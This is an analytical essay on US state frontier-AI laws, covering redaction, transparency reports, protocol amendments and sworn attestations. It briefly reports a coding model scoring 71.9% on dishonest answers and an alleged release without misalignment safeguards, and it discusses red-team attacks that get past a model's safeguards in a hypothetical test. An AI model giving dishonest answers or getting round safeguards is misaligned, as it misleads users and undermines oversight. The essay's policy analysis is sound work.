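The access row matters most. Under either earlier bill, an official who doubted a redaction could have asked to read the passage. Now an attorney general would presumably need a subpoena or a lawsuit, and some reason for suspicion before starting either. Because of the retention duty, the text should at least still exist by then. New York's new office might also get access through the developer's disclosure statement, since the office decides what information the statement must contain. But the Act's own list for that statement covers identity, ownership and contacts,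 so a demand for redacted safety information would be open to challenge.

The access clauses in the earlier bills were also narrow, covering the protocol and, in SB 1047, the auditor's report. The clause in the RAISE Act of June 2025 did not mention the detailed test records that the same bill required, so officials' right to see evidence that a company had followed its protocol would have been less clear than their right to read the full protocol.

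Both bills gave the state access on request, which officials could exercise by reading a passage on the company's premises. State access therefore didn't require a central government archive of every laboratory's security details, which would raise a fair concern about spying. If the attorney general did receive a protocol, SB 1047 exempted it from public records requests.

### What developers disclose

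*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) provides the most thorough evidence. It scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, on topics from training data to whistleblower policies. Seven companies submitted their own reports, and the researchers compiled the other six from public material. Two team members scored each indicator independently and agreed 89.4% of the time. The companies could then contest their scores and add information, which raised the average by almost ten points.

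The final average was 41 out of 100. The table shows the indicators closest to what the state laws require.

| What the company discloses | Companies out of 13 |
|---|---|
| Results of capability tests, at release | 12 |
| Measures against theft of the model's weights | 8 |
| Risk thresholds | 7 |
| Outside parties it hired to evaluate risks | 5 |
| Results of risk tests, at release | 4 |
| Tests of how well its mitigations work | 3 |
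| Code and prompts that let outsiders repeat its risk tests | 1 |
| Overlap between training data and test questions | 0 |

Companies publish capability results far more often than risk results, probably because good capability scores help them advertise, while Wan and colleagues suggest that publishing risk results could expose them to lawsuits. Only AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI published risk results at release. Google, Meta, Amazon and xAI did not. The new laws require summaries of such results from any of them that counts as a large frontier developer, so the laws could noticeably increase disclosure.

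The average was 58 in 2024, but its fall since then is weak evidence that companies became more secretive, because the researchers kept only nine indicators unchanged, made several others stricter and added 55 new ones. The drop in cooperation is easier to interpret. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's summary page, shows that the share of contacted companies that agreed to submit reports fell from 74% to 30%.

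The Index cannot show what the state laws have achieved, because it scored companies' flagship models as of May 2025, before any of the laws existed. There does not yet seem to be a published comparison of transparency reports under SB 53. *Evaluation Cards*, the closest work from 2026, introduces a tool that combines scattered information about AI tests into one record. The tool covers 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and 101,843 results, and reveals systematic gaps in reporting. Readers of current reports cannot reliably compare results from different sources or identify what a report omits, which matters for the laws because readers will not ask about omissions they do not notice. But the tool covers AI testing in general, so it provides only indirect evidence about catastrophic risk.

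### What publication can achieve

An analysis of SB 53 in the California Legislature called the bill "very light-touch" and described transparency as its way of ensuring safety and accountability. This approach relies heavily on the people who read the documents.

Outsiders can compare companies, as SaferAI's graders did with the safety protocols. Comparison is a good way to find omissions, because readers need no special access to see that one company reports a test of its safeguards and another does not.

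Customers can also apply pressure, and the Index offers some evidence of this. Companies that sell mainly to businesses scored more than twice as high on average as those that serve both businesses and consumers, and they took the top three places (IBM with 95, Writer with 72 and AI21 Labs with 66). Wan and colleagues suggest that a business that builds on a model takes on some of its risks and so wants assurances. However, a bank has much more reason to ask whether a model leaks its data than whether it helps strangers make a nerve agent, because most of the harm from a nerve agent would fall on other people. Investors also have less reason to ask about such harms, unless they expect a disaster to ruin the company. The top scorers are also not typical of the developers these laws target. IBM put the total cost of its model at about $10 million, which is almost certainly too little to pay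 for 10^26 operations.

The most dependable benefit of publication is probably that it creates evidence for courts. A published protocol puts on record what the company promised, and a dated transparency report puts on record what it claimed when it released the model. If an employee or an incident later reveals different facts, the attorney general can compare them with these documents. The documents serve this purpose even if hardly anyone reads them when they come out.

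None of these mechanisms lets a reader test the claims. Suppose a company reports that its model scored below the threshold for biological weapons. The score might be low because the model is safe, because the questions were unsuitable, or because the testers stopped after a day. The public cannot repeat the test, since it can usually use only the released version, whose safeguards block the relevant answers. A reader who knew the method could recognise a badly designed test, but would still have to trust the company about the result. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin et al., 2025) proposes 28 criteria for reporting chemical and biological tests, because reports often lack the information that third parties need to judge an evaluation's quality. SB 53 encourages developers to follow best practices in their disclosures but does not require them to.

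### Too many redactions or too much detail

The developer decides which redactions are necessary, and under the enacted transparency rules no official routinely sees the redacted text. A developer could redact a threshold because it looks lax and claim that it is a trade secret.

The duty to justify redactions offers some protection. The company would have to write "trade secret" beside the gap, and readers would ask why its competitors can publish their thresholds. A dishonest justification might also violate the ban on misleading statements about how the company manages catastrophic risk, although the exception for reasonable statements made in good faith would make this difficult to prove. These checks should discourage crude abuse, but they do little about a redaction that is plausible but unnecessary, because nobody can judge whether a redaction is necessary without reading the redacted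 text. The access clauses in the earlier bills would have addressed that problem better.

Publishing too much can also help attackers, for example by identifying the subjects on which a model is most helpful to a weapon-maker or the wording that defeats its safeguards. If a company publishes its test questions, later models may train on them, which would make the test less useful. The statutes do not list this risk as a ground for redaction, though "public safety" would probably cover test questions on dangerous subjects.

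But attackers and honest readers mostly want different information. To judge a test, a reader needs to know how many questions it had, who wrote them, how well experts did, how hard the testers tried and which result would have stopped the release. None of this seems likely to help someone produce a pathogen. On computer security, Wan and colleagues similarly argue that companies can describe their protections against theft at the level the Index asks for "with minimal, if any, loss to security". They observe that Anthropic and Google both disclose enough to earn this point, though both cite security as a reason for withholding other information. The Index asks only for a general description of security measures, however, so this does not show how much more a company could safely disclose.

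A confidential channel seems best for details that are useful to both groups. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) says that several developers already share many details of their tests with national AI safety institutes. It also argues that fuller public reports would let a wider range of experts suggest improvements to the tests, a benefit that a confidential channel cannot provide.

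### Redacting a paragraph on a biological-weapons test

Suppose the example developer's protocol requires a test of the model's knowledge of biological weapons. If the model answers 60 or more of 120 questions correctly, the company may release it only if outside testers then get past its safeguards in fewer than 10 of 1,000 attempts. The company drafts this paragraph for its transparency report, with "stage C" and "method M" standing in for the real details:

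> We switched off the model's safeguards and gave it 120 questions about producing and releasing dangerous pathogens. Twelve virologists who had not seen the questions answered 54 correctly on average. The model answered 66 correctly, above our threshold of 60. We therefore hired an outside firm to attack the safeguards. It obtained prohibited help in 9 of 1,000 attempts, below our limit of 10. The model did best on stage C of production, with 21 correct answers out of 24. Six of the nine successful attacks used method M.

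Only the last two sentences contain anything that would clearly help an attacker. The company could publish the rest unchanged and end the paragraph like this:

> The model did best on [redacted: one stage of production; naming it would show attackers where the model is most useful; public safety], with 21 correct answers out of 24. Six of the nine successful attacks used [redacted: a way around the safeguards; describing it would help others repeat it; public safety].

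This is what each reader could still judge:

| Question | Public | State regulator without special access | Auditor with the full text and test records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the company keep to its protocol, if its numbers are right? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Are the numbers right? | No | No | Yes, from the test logs |
| Were the questions a good test? | Partly, from the experts' score | Partly, from the experts' score | Yes, with help from biologists |
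| Does method M still work? | No | No | Yes, by trying it |
| Were the redactions necessary? | Only whether the reasons sound plausible | Only whether the reasons sound plausible | Yes |

The first two columns are identical because the enacted transparency rules give the regulator the same document as everyone else. The auditor's column assumes full access because an audit would add little without it.

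The company's lawyers might prefer a different paragraph:

> We assessed biological risks under our protocol, with the help of outside testers, and the results supported release.

This sentence contains no redactions, so the company has nothing to justify and no unredacted text to keep. But it leaves out the fact that the model beat the virologists and crossed the threshold. An attorney general could argue that it does not summarise the results or that it misleads by omission, and might well win. Still, the word "summaries" gives the company a defence, and the careful version would have exposed the company to more questions. Requiring every summary to include the test, the score and the threshold would remove much of the advantage of leaving results out, without forcing the company to publish anything dangerous.

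Even the careful version leaves to the auditor the question of how the outside firm counted partial successes. The firm counted 9 successful attacks against a limit of 10. If it also got half of a prohibited answer on three other attempts and recorded them as failures, a stricter count would give 12, and the protocol would have forbidden the release.

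## Reviewing the protocol each year and changing it

The limit of 10 successful attacks in that example binds the company only while it stays in the protocol. The company may change its protocol whenever it likes, but the states set two conditions. A large frontier developer must review its protocol at least once a year and update it "as appropriate". If it materially modifies the protocol, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. AGORA's copy of SB 53, the New York State Legislature's text and the Illinois General Assembly's bill use nearly identical words. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) confirms that the enacted Illinois Act, whose protocol duty starts in 2028, keeps both conditions.

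These duties are light. A review can end without any change, and the developer does not have to disclose who took part or what they examined. It does not have to keep minutes, because the five-year retention rule covers only redacted text. If an attorney general asked about last year's review, the company could produce an email from a lawyer saying they had reread the protocol and found it satisfactory. The statutes set no standard that would make this inadequate.

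A developer that skips the annual review might not be fined, because New York's penalty clause does not mention a missed review. One that promises an annual review in its protocol is easier to penalise, because skipping the review then breaks the protocol.

### Quarterly summaries of internal risk

Developers often use a model internally for some time before its transparency report is due. In the meantime, the developer must send the state a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, by default every three months. In California, the developer can set another reasonable schedule by notifying the Office of Emergency Services in writing, but in New York the new office has to agree to it.

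Neither statute specifies what a summary must contain. The word "any" suggests that a developer who made no assessment during the quarter has nothing to send. How much the state learns therefore depends on how often the protocol requires such assessments. OpenAI's protocol, for example, covers internal use in only some cases.

The two states also differ in what officials may do with these summaries. California limits access to staff with a specific need to know. Its statute lets officials forward incident reports and employees' reports to the legislature, the governor or federal agencies, but does not mention the summaries. New York's office may forward the summaries to other government bodies and must consider sending them to the attorney general. New York's rule seems better, because a summary suggesting that a developer broke its protocol is of little use unless it reaches the attorney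 general, who can sue.

(New York's confidentiality clause seems to contain a drafting slip. It exempts assessments filed under section 1421 from public records requests, but the duty to file them is in section 1422. A court would probably read the clause as the legislature meant it.)

### Telling a real review from a formality

OpenAI's protocol under SB 53 is its governance framework, which it promises to assess at least every 12 months from the date the law took effect. The first assessment is therefore due by 1 January 2027. The factors include changes in law, model capabilities, safeguards and industry standards, as well as incidents affecting the industry. Several senior people, including the head of preparedness and the chief information security officer, may propose changes, and the legal department oversees the process. OpenAI presents material updates to a safety committee of the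 OpenAI Foundation's board and publishes them in a changelog with justifications.

This is a decent outline, and OpenAI would break its own protocol by ignoring it. But the board committee receives material updates "for oversight", which may not mean it can reject them. The legal department also decides which updates are necessary, and lawyers have good reason to prefer promises that the company can't fail to keep. OpenAI commits to a remediation plan if it finds that it has not adhered to the EU's Code of Practice, but it makes no such commitment for California.

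A more demanding review could work through the following evidence.

| Evidence | Question for the reviewers | What the record should show |
|---|---|---|
| New evaluations | Did a model come close to a threshold, and can the tests still tell dangerous models from harmless ones? | Every model's score since the last review |
| Incidents and near misses, at the company and elsewhere | Would the protocol have prevented this? | The clause that worked or failed in each case |
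| New standards and competitors' protocols | Which better practices has the company not adopted? | A reason for each omission |
| Exceptions and disputes over wording | Where did staff depart from the text or disagree about it? | The reading the company chose, and who chose it |

The head of safety could draft the conclusions and a board committee could approve them, so that the executive who wants to launch the next model does not make the final decision. The record should include dissenting views and the reasons for leaving a clause unchanged. If the record includes no score, incident or standard from the past 12 months, the review was probably a formality.

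Timing matters too. Reviewers who set a threshold before they know how the next model scores cannot fit the threshold to the score.

### What counts as material, and who judges the justification

Neither California nor New York defines a "material" modification. US securities law offers a plausible model: courts ask whether a reasonable investor would consider a fact important. By analogy, a change to the protocol is material if a reasonable reader would think it affects how the company handles catastrophic risk. Raising the cyber threshold from 20 solved tasks to 26 would qualify, but renaming a committee would not. Changes that make the protocol stricter also count, so a company that lowers the threshold to 15 has to justify the change too.

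A company can also change its standard without editing the protocol. OpenAI, for example, could rewrite its separate incident plan, or the part of the Preparedness Framework that its protocol cites for details on how the company governs deployment. It is unclear whether that would be a material modification of the protocol.

Flexible clauses have a similar effect. The Decoder reported that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 lets the company adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided that overall risk does not increase. A developer with such a clause in its statutory protocol could relax its safeguards while still following the protocol, and would arguably have no modification to publish.

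A third route is reinterpretation. In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without the safeguards against misalignment that its framework required for a model with high cyber capability, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant those safeguards only for models that could also act autonomously over long periods, according to Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, written for the Midas Project. Gallagher also describes a case from before SB 53, in which xAI released a coding model that scored 71.9% on dishonest answers a week after publishing its limit of 50%. xAI argued that the limit did not apply to a coding model. A company that can interpret its protocol in its own favour when it releases a model has little need to amend it, although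 an attorney general could still sue for a breach of the original text.

When a developer publishes a material change, no agency approves its justification, and the statutes do not say what makes a justification adequate. "Our competitors have released similar models" would apparently be enough, if true. An invented reason could violate the ban on misleading statements about how the company manages catastrophic risk. It is less clear whether a stock phrase such as "updated to reflect current practice" would be enough. New York fines developers for failing to publish a "compliant document", so its attorney general could argue that a sentence that explains nothing is not a justification.

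### Lowering a standard before a release

The main weakness in the duty to comply is that the developer can amend the protocol. If releasing a new model would violate the protocol, the developer can weaken it first, then release the model and comply with the weaker version.

Anthropic's *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025) praises the law's guarantee against unannounced changes. Gallagher argues that nothing stops companies from weakening commitments that become inconvenient. Both are right about the statutory protocol, since a developer may lower its standard but must announce that it has done so.

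Gallagher's main example is Anthropic's withdrawal of its pledge to pause development in February 2026. The example illustrates a different gap, because the pledge was in Anthropic's voluntary policy, not in its protocol under SB 53. The rule on material modifications, which prevents quiet changes to protocols, does not cover voluntary policies. Anthropic published its reasons for the change, but the rule did not require it to.

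It can be hard to tell whether a revision has lowered a standard, as an earlier case shows. OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, shortly before it released o3. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) presents the revision as a sharper focus on the most important risks, with stronger requirements for reducing them. Fortune (2025) reported that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, objected that the company no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models, while other experts praised the framework's clearer risk categories. Readers can verify that OpenAI dropped this requirement, but whether the new framework was weaker overall is a matter of judgement.

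There is a serious argument for letting companies lower their standards. If a company cannot change a rule that would halt its business, it may be tempted to skew the test instead, which would be much harder for outsiders to detect. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, said that it created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", as quoted by Gallagher, though he does not believe that Anthropic gave in to the pressure. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* similarly judges it better to be honest about constraints than to keep commitments that a company will not follow, but raises the concern that other developers will use the change as an excuse.

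This argument supports letting developers change their protocols, but not between a failed test and the model's release. A legislature could require a developer to judge each model by the protocol in force when its evaluation began, unless the new version is stricter. Because a company with a badly designed test would then sometimes have to hold back a harmless model or add unnecessary safeguards, the rule could allow exceptions with a regulator's consent. A less restrictive alternative would let the release go ahead but require the developer to include the model's results under both versions in the transparency report.

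A revision made at a suspicious moment may not weaken the protocol. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, just after it had determined that its unreleased Astra model might have reached the framework's critical threshold for cyber capabilities. Two weeks later, OpenAI still gave Astra the critical rating, its first at that level, and said the model required stronger safeguards, according to its *Path to Astra*. The rating alone does not show whether the rewritten framework will be stricter or looser for the next such model.

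### Annual reviews and faster models

OpenAI gave its first "High" cyber rating to a model in February 2026 and its first "Critical" one about seven months later, in September. A developer on the same timeline that reviewed its protocol every January would have reached both levels between reviews.

A year is only the longest interval allowed between reviews, and active companies revise their policies much more often. Anthropic's voluntary *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) went from version 3.0 on 24 February 2026, according to its changelog, to version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July. The annual duty probably matters most for a company that would otherwise leave its protocol unchanged.

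For fast-moving models, tying reviews and new tests to events is more useful, but a vague trigger lets the company decide whether it has been met. Google's framework commits it to new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". In February 2026, Google updated Gemini 3's Deep Think mode, which then scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. According to Gallagher, the company first replied that its existing evaluations still applied, and later that it had also run additional ones. A numerical trigger, such as METR's threshold of a doubling in effective compute, would leave less room for such disputes.

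### Changes published since January 2026

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI seems to have published a material change to its compliance framework, with a justification, since SB 53 took effect, though there are two possible signs of such a change.

Anthropic's December 2025 announcement did not list harmful manipulation among the risks its framework covers, but a later Anthropic page on its voluntary commitments lists it. Anthropic may have widened the framework, or the announcement may have omitted a risk the framework already covered. Adding a whole category of risk looks like a material change, but SB 53 does not cover manipulation, so the company could argue that the addition is immaterial for California's purposes.

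OpenAI's governance framework dates from 28 May 2026, almost five months after the law took effect. The Midas Project's complaint in February assumed that the Preparedness Framework was the one that bound OpenAI under SB 53. If that was correct, replacing it with a new document was surely a material change. In its announcement, OpenAI gave the general reason of explaining how its practices align with emerging legal requirements, but did not list what had changed. ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to companies' policy pages, has since recorded only layout changes on the announcement page. Its comparison does not cover the framework itself, which is a separate file.

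The lack of published changes is weak evidence that these companies have kept their standards steady. Both documents are new, and a company does not have to publish a change it considers immaterial. The first annual reviews under SB 53 are due around the end of 2026 and should provide better evidence, at least if they lead to changes.

### A year for the example developer

Suppose the example developer's protocol contains the checkable cyber clause, which requires extra safeguards before release if a model solves at least 20 of 40 tasks. In 2027, when both the California and New York laws are in force, the developer releases two substantially modified versions of its model and changes the threshold once.

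| Date in 2027 | What the company does | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|
| 10 February | Releases version A, which solved 17 tasks, with a transparency report | Public |
| 31 March | Sends its first summary of risk from internal use | Confidential, to both states |
| 14 May | Finds that version B solves 24 tasks | Company only |
| 28 May | Completes the annual review, in which a board committee approves raising the threshold to 26 | Company only |
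| 1 June | Puts the changed protocol into effect | Company only, until publication |
| 8 June | Releases version B without the extra safeguards, with a transparency report | Public |
| 30 June | Sends its second summary | Confidential, to both states |
| 1 July | Publishes the changed protocol and a justification, on the last permitted day | Public |
| 30 September | Sends its third summary | Confidential, to both states |
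| 31 December | Sends its fourth summary | Confidential, to both states |

For 23 days, customers use version B while the protocol on the company's website still has the old threshold of 20. If the transparency report includes the score of 24, any careful reader will notice an apparent breach, so the company has a practical reason to publish the change by 8 June. If the company reports only that version B "met our cyber threshold", readers probably won't notice anything before July. That statement would arguably be misleading, because the public could look up only the old threshold.

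The statutes do not specify which version binds the company during those 23 days. An attorney general could argue that a developer must comply with the protocol it has published, since outsiders cannot hold it to any other. The company would answer that the 30-day period would be pointless if no change took effect before publication. The attorney general's reading better fits the law's purpose, though the company's is a natural reading of the text.

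The company could have avoided this dispute by publishing the new threshold and its justification on 1 June. Releasing the same model a week later, with the same safeguards missing, would then almost certainly have been lawful. The minutes of 28 May might show that the committee already knew the score of 24 when it approved a threshold of 26, but the company had no duty to keep minutes.

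## Attesting to a regulator, under oath or otherwise

When the example developer released version B in June 2027, several people in the company knew that the model had crossed the threshold still published on its website. None of the three enacted state laws would have required any of them to tell a regulator in writing whether the company was following its protocol. A duty to attest would fill that gap. Its effect would depend on the wording of the statement, who signs it, and whether they sign under oath.

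### Four kinds of statement

The statements in the table differ mainly in who is liable if they are false and what the state must prove about that person's state of mind. The prison terms come from the general criminal law of New York and California, not from any AI statute.

| Instrument | Example | Who is liable | State of mind | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public statement | A transparency report or blog post under the RAISE Act | The company | None, but honest and reasonable statements are exempt | $1 million, or $3 million for a later violation |
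| Unsworn filing | New York's disclosure statement | The company, and anyone who knowingly files a falsehood | None for the company's fine; knowledge for the crime | $1,000 a day for the company; 364 days in jail for the person, or four years if they meant to defraud the state |
| Signed certification | The yearly statement in the final SB 1047 | The company; the officer only if some other law makes the lie a crime | Depends on the statute | Depends on the statute |
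| Statement under penalty of perjury | The yearly certification in SB 1047 as of April 2024 | The officer who signs | Knowledge that a material statement is false | Four years in prison in California |

A signature establishes who made a statement, which matters when dozens of people draft a document and nobody is responsible for it. It creates no new offence by itself. An oath adds the threat of prison, but prosecutors then have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that the signer knew the statement was false.

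Under section 125 of California's Penal Code, an unqualified statement of something a person does not know to be true is equivalent to a statement of something they know to be false. An officer who swears "we followed our protocol" without knowing whether staff did could therefore face a perjury charge, even if they had never heard of a breach. A jury might well acquit an officer who sincerely believed the statement, but few officers would want to rely on that.

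### The ban on false statements

The enacted laws come closest to an attestation duty in their ban on false statements. New York's amended RAISE Act prohibits frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. It also prohibits large developers from making such statements about whether they have implemented and complied with their protocols. The act exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. California's SB 53 has the same ban and exception.

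The exception requires both honesty and reasonable care. Suppose the example developer reports that outside testers got past its safeguards in 9 of 1,000 attempts, and the testing firm later finds that it miscounted. If the company had checked the firm's log with ordinary care, the exception should protect it. Now suppose the chief executive tells an interviewer that the company always follows its protocol, and sincerely believes this, but has never asked anyone. The statement is honest but probably not reasonable, so the company could be fined if it turns out to be false. In effect, the attorney general can win by showing carelessness and does not have to prove a lie. (A summary in the National Law Review describes a ban on "knowingly" false statements, but the ban in the amended Act does not contain that word.)

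The interview counts because the ban covers more than the documents the Act requires. Advertising, blog posts and testimony could all violate it.

However, the Act does not require a company to state that it complied. A transparency report has to summarise the steps the developer took to fulfil its protocol for the model, and a careful lawyer can list these without mentioning any that staff skipped. An attorney general could call the list misleading, but would have a much easier case if the law had required the company to state whether it had complied. This seems to be the best argument for requiring some form of attestation, and it applies whether or not the attestation is sworn.

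### New York's disclosure statement

New York does require a regular statement to a regulator, but the statement concerns the company, not the safety of its models. A large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless it has a current disclosure statement on file with the new office. The statement must give:

- the developer's identity and every name under which it does business
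- the addresses of its headquarters and of its New York offices
- its owners, which for a private company means everyone who holds at least 5% or did so in the past five years, and for a public company everyone who holds at least 50%
- a first, second and third contact.

The first contact receives officials' inquiries, but the Act does not make that person responsible for compliance.

The developer must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the model changes owners or the reported information changes materially. A private laboratory that sells a 6% stake to a new investor would presumably have to file again.

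If the statement contains false information, the office can, after notice and a hearing, fine the company $1,000 for each day the error goes uncorrected. The office does not have to show that the company knew the information was false. A full year of fines would total $365,000, about 0.02% of the example developer's annual revenue. The attorney general could perhaps seek a larger penalty by arguing that a false statement is not the "compliant document" that the Act requires.

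The registration portal is already open. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*, large developers including OpenAI and Anthropic must register by 1 January 2027, and a state spokesperson declined to detail how officials would act against companies that do not register.

The office might be able to ask for more than the Act's list. The office prescribes the form of the statement, may write rules to implement the Act, and may consider additional reporting requirements that would "facilitate safety and transparency". These powers would easily cover a signature line for an authorised officer. A yearly certification of compliance would be a bigger step. The office could defend it as a reporting requirement. A developer could reply that the legislature chose a list about ownership and left breaches of the protocol to the attorney general.

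The Department of Financial Services, which houses the office, may want to try. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that the department has led in cybersecurity regulation for almost a decade and may seek a similar role in AI. Its cybersecurity rules already require firms to file a signed statement about their compliance every year.

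### Filing a false instrument in New York

An unsworn filing can still lead to a criminal conviction. New York's Penal Law makes it a crime to present a document to a public office while knowing that it contains a false statement and believing that the office will keep it in its records. This offence, called offering a false instrument for filing, is a misdemeanour, or a felony if the person also intends to defraud the state. It does not require an oath or even a signature. The RAISE Act leaves the offence intact because the Act's duties are "cumulative" with those under other laws.

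The offence should cover disclosure statements, incident reports and summaries of risk from internal use. The department's guidance already sets quarterly deadlines for the summaries, according to the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. The offence would not normally cover the safety protocol or a transparency report, since the developer only has to publish these on its website. The office may consider making developers send it their protocols, which would make the offence more likely to cover them. But a protocol consists largely of promises, and prosecutors would need a false statement of fact in it, such as a description of a test that the company does not run.

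The offence is awkward to apply to documents that many people write. Suppose a scientist reports that a model solved 24 hacking tasks, somebody changes this to 14 in a later draft, and a paralegal uploads the summary. The paralegal has presented a false document without knowing it was false. Prosecutors could pursue whoever changed the number, but would first have to find out which of several people did it. If an officer had signed the summary and recorded how they checked it, investigators could at least start with that officer and that record.

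Knowingly lying to the New York office is therefore probably already a crime. An oath would make it clearer whom to prosecute and might increase the penalty, but it would change less than the word "perjury" suggests.

### How SB 1047 lost its oath

The early versions of SB 1047 relied heavily on oaths. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), the March 2024 version required a developer to decide before training whether it could reasonably exclude the possibility that the model would have a hazardous capability, such as helping to create a weapon that causes mass casualties. A developer that could exclude that possibility had to certify its conclusion under penalty of perjury.

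The committee's analysis mentions perjury only for that certificate. By 16 April, the California Legislature's text also applied the penalty of perjury to a post-training certificate setting out the test methods and results, and to the yearly certification of compliance. The version that passed in August had no perjury clause for developers.

| | March 2024 | 16 April 2024 | Final text, August 2024 |
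|---|---|---|---|
| Sworn statement before training | Yes, if the developer could exclude hazardous capabilities | Yes, if the developer claimed an exemption on that ground | No |
| Yearly statement about compliance | Certification | Certification under penalty of perjury | Statement of compliance |
| Who signs the yearly statement | Chief technology officer or a more senior officer | Same | Same |
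| Models that need one | Those without a safety determination | Those without an exemption | All covered models still in use |
| Contents | Details of the model's risks | Dangerous capabilities, test outcomes, and the risk that the protocol is not enough | Similar, plus how the officer verified compliance |
| Recipient | New Frontier Model Division | Same | Attorney general |

The oath before training is hard to defend because a developer seeking an exemption would have had to swear that a model it had not yet trained would perform worse on the relevant benchmarks than a model that plainly lacked hazardous capabilities. A developer that erred in good faith still counted as compliant if it reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until it met the bill's other duties. But this rule did not mention perjury, so it might not have done much to reassure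 an anxious officer.

Critics focused on the threat of prison. In a June 2024 letter, the start-up investor Y Combinator argued that a penalty of perjury could send software developers to jail merely for failing to anticipate misuse. This misdescribed perjury, which requires a knowing falsehood, and Senator Wiener made a similar point in reply. The worry was more reasonable for the sworn forecast, because an officer who swears to a prediction about dangerous capabilities cannot easily show afterwards what they believed at the time.

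When Wiener announced the removal of the clause in August 2024, he said that opponents had misrepresented it and that a civil penalty would be enough to deter lying to the government. The final text may not have provided one. In the California Legislature's version of August 2024, the main civil penalty for developers applied only if a violation caused harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety. If an officer had signed a false statement that led to no harm or imminent threat, the attorney general could have sought an injunction but apparently not that penalty.

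The final text improved on the sworn version in another respect. It required the signing officer to describe how they had verified compliance, including which materials they had reviewed and which tests supported the statement, and to give contact details for any third parties they had relied on. An investigator could have used this description to decide which documents to request and whom to call. The developer had to submit its first statement within 30 days of putting the model into use, so officials would have received it while the evidence was recent.

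Replacing the Frontier Model Division with the attorney general as recipient had drawbacks as well as benefits. The Division would have reviewed the certifications and published summaries of its findings. The attorney general could sue, but had no duty to publish anything about the statements and probably had fewer staff who could judge a capability test.

Newsom vetoed the bill even after the oath was removed. SB 53 brought back neither the oath nor the signed statement.

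### The federal bill relies on auditors' signatures

Representative Jay Obernolte's FRONTIER bill in the U.S. House, the *Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act* (2026), requires signatures from outside reviewers but not from any officer of the developer. The lead auditor must sign the yearly audit report and certify its results. The largest developers would also need a licensed verification organisation, whose lead partner must certify that its assessment is accurate and omits nothing material. The example developer has spent $1.5 billion on AI development in 36 months, below the $10 billion threshold for that second check, so it would need only the auditor's signature.

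The bill's ban on false statements is weaker than New York's. It covers only statements in transparency reports, and only those the developer knows are inaccurate or misleading. It repeats the exception for good-faith statements, which adds little because a developer that knows a statement is inaccurate can hardly make it in good faith. If the example developer's chief executive made the same careless claim in an interview, the company would not violate the federal ban.

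Two things partly make up for this. The bill would require a yearly disclosure statement with nearly the same contents as New York's, and the penalty for a false one would be $10,000 a day, ten times New York's. A general federal law also makes it a crime to lie knowingly and wilfully to a federal agency about something material, so a false filing with the Commerce Department could lead to prosecution even without an oath.

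The bill would also bar states from imposing new obligations on developers to disclose how they manage catastrophic risk. That would probably stop a state from introducing its own attestation duty.

### What an oath might achieve

The main argument for an oath is that people ask questions before they sign. An officer of the example developer who had to attest to its conduct in 2027 would want to know why version B came out without the extra safeguards, and somebody would have to give her an answer. She would probably ask the heads of testing and security to sign smaller statements about their own work, and they would keep the logs that supported them. This could happen without anybody going to prison, as long as the signer had something to lose. (The record of signed certifications in finance and cybersecurity provides some evidence on whether officers really behave this way.)

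A signed certification without an oath provides nearly all the help in proving a violation that supporters can also argue for in a sworn one. Under New York's ban, the attorney general brings a civil case and can win against a company that was merely careless. An attestation helps with that case by giving the attorney general a clear claim to test, the name of the person who made it and a record of what that person checked. A perjury case requires proof of what one person knew, so a prosecutor would probably want an email or a witness to show that the signer had been told about the breach.

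An oath adds pressure on an officer who knows about a serious breach and is deciding whether to lie about it. Such cases are presumably rare, but they are among those that matter most to the public. Personally risking prison might deter this officer even if a fine on the company would not.

### Objections to an oath

The objection that safety is uncertain is strong against only some attestations. It would be unfair to make an officer swear that a model will never help a terrorist, because no officer can know that. But an officer can check the records to confirm whether the testers ran 40 tasks and whether the model solved 24 of them. The final SB 1047 handled the remaining uncertainty sensibly by requiring the statement to assess the risk that following the protocol would not prevent critical harm, so the officer did not have to claim certainty.

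An oath could also make protocols vaguer. Companies already have some incentive to avoid precise promises, and an officer who could go to prison for signing a false certificate would have a personal incentive as well. That officer could have "we do not release" changed to "we consider". A sworn statement about a vague protocol could be worse than none, because it would make an empty document look serious. A legislature that wants sworn statements should therefore first set minimum content for protocols.

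Critics can also object that the signer may become a scapegoat who must certify decisions that somebody else makes. SB 1047 reduced this risk by requiring a senior officer to sign, but a chief executive who wants to launch can still overrule a chief technology officer. Requiring the person who approves releases to sign would be better. Allowing signers to list exceptions would also help protect them, since they could report a breach instead of hiding it or resigning.

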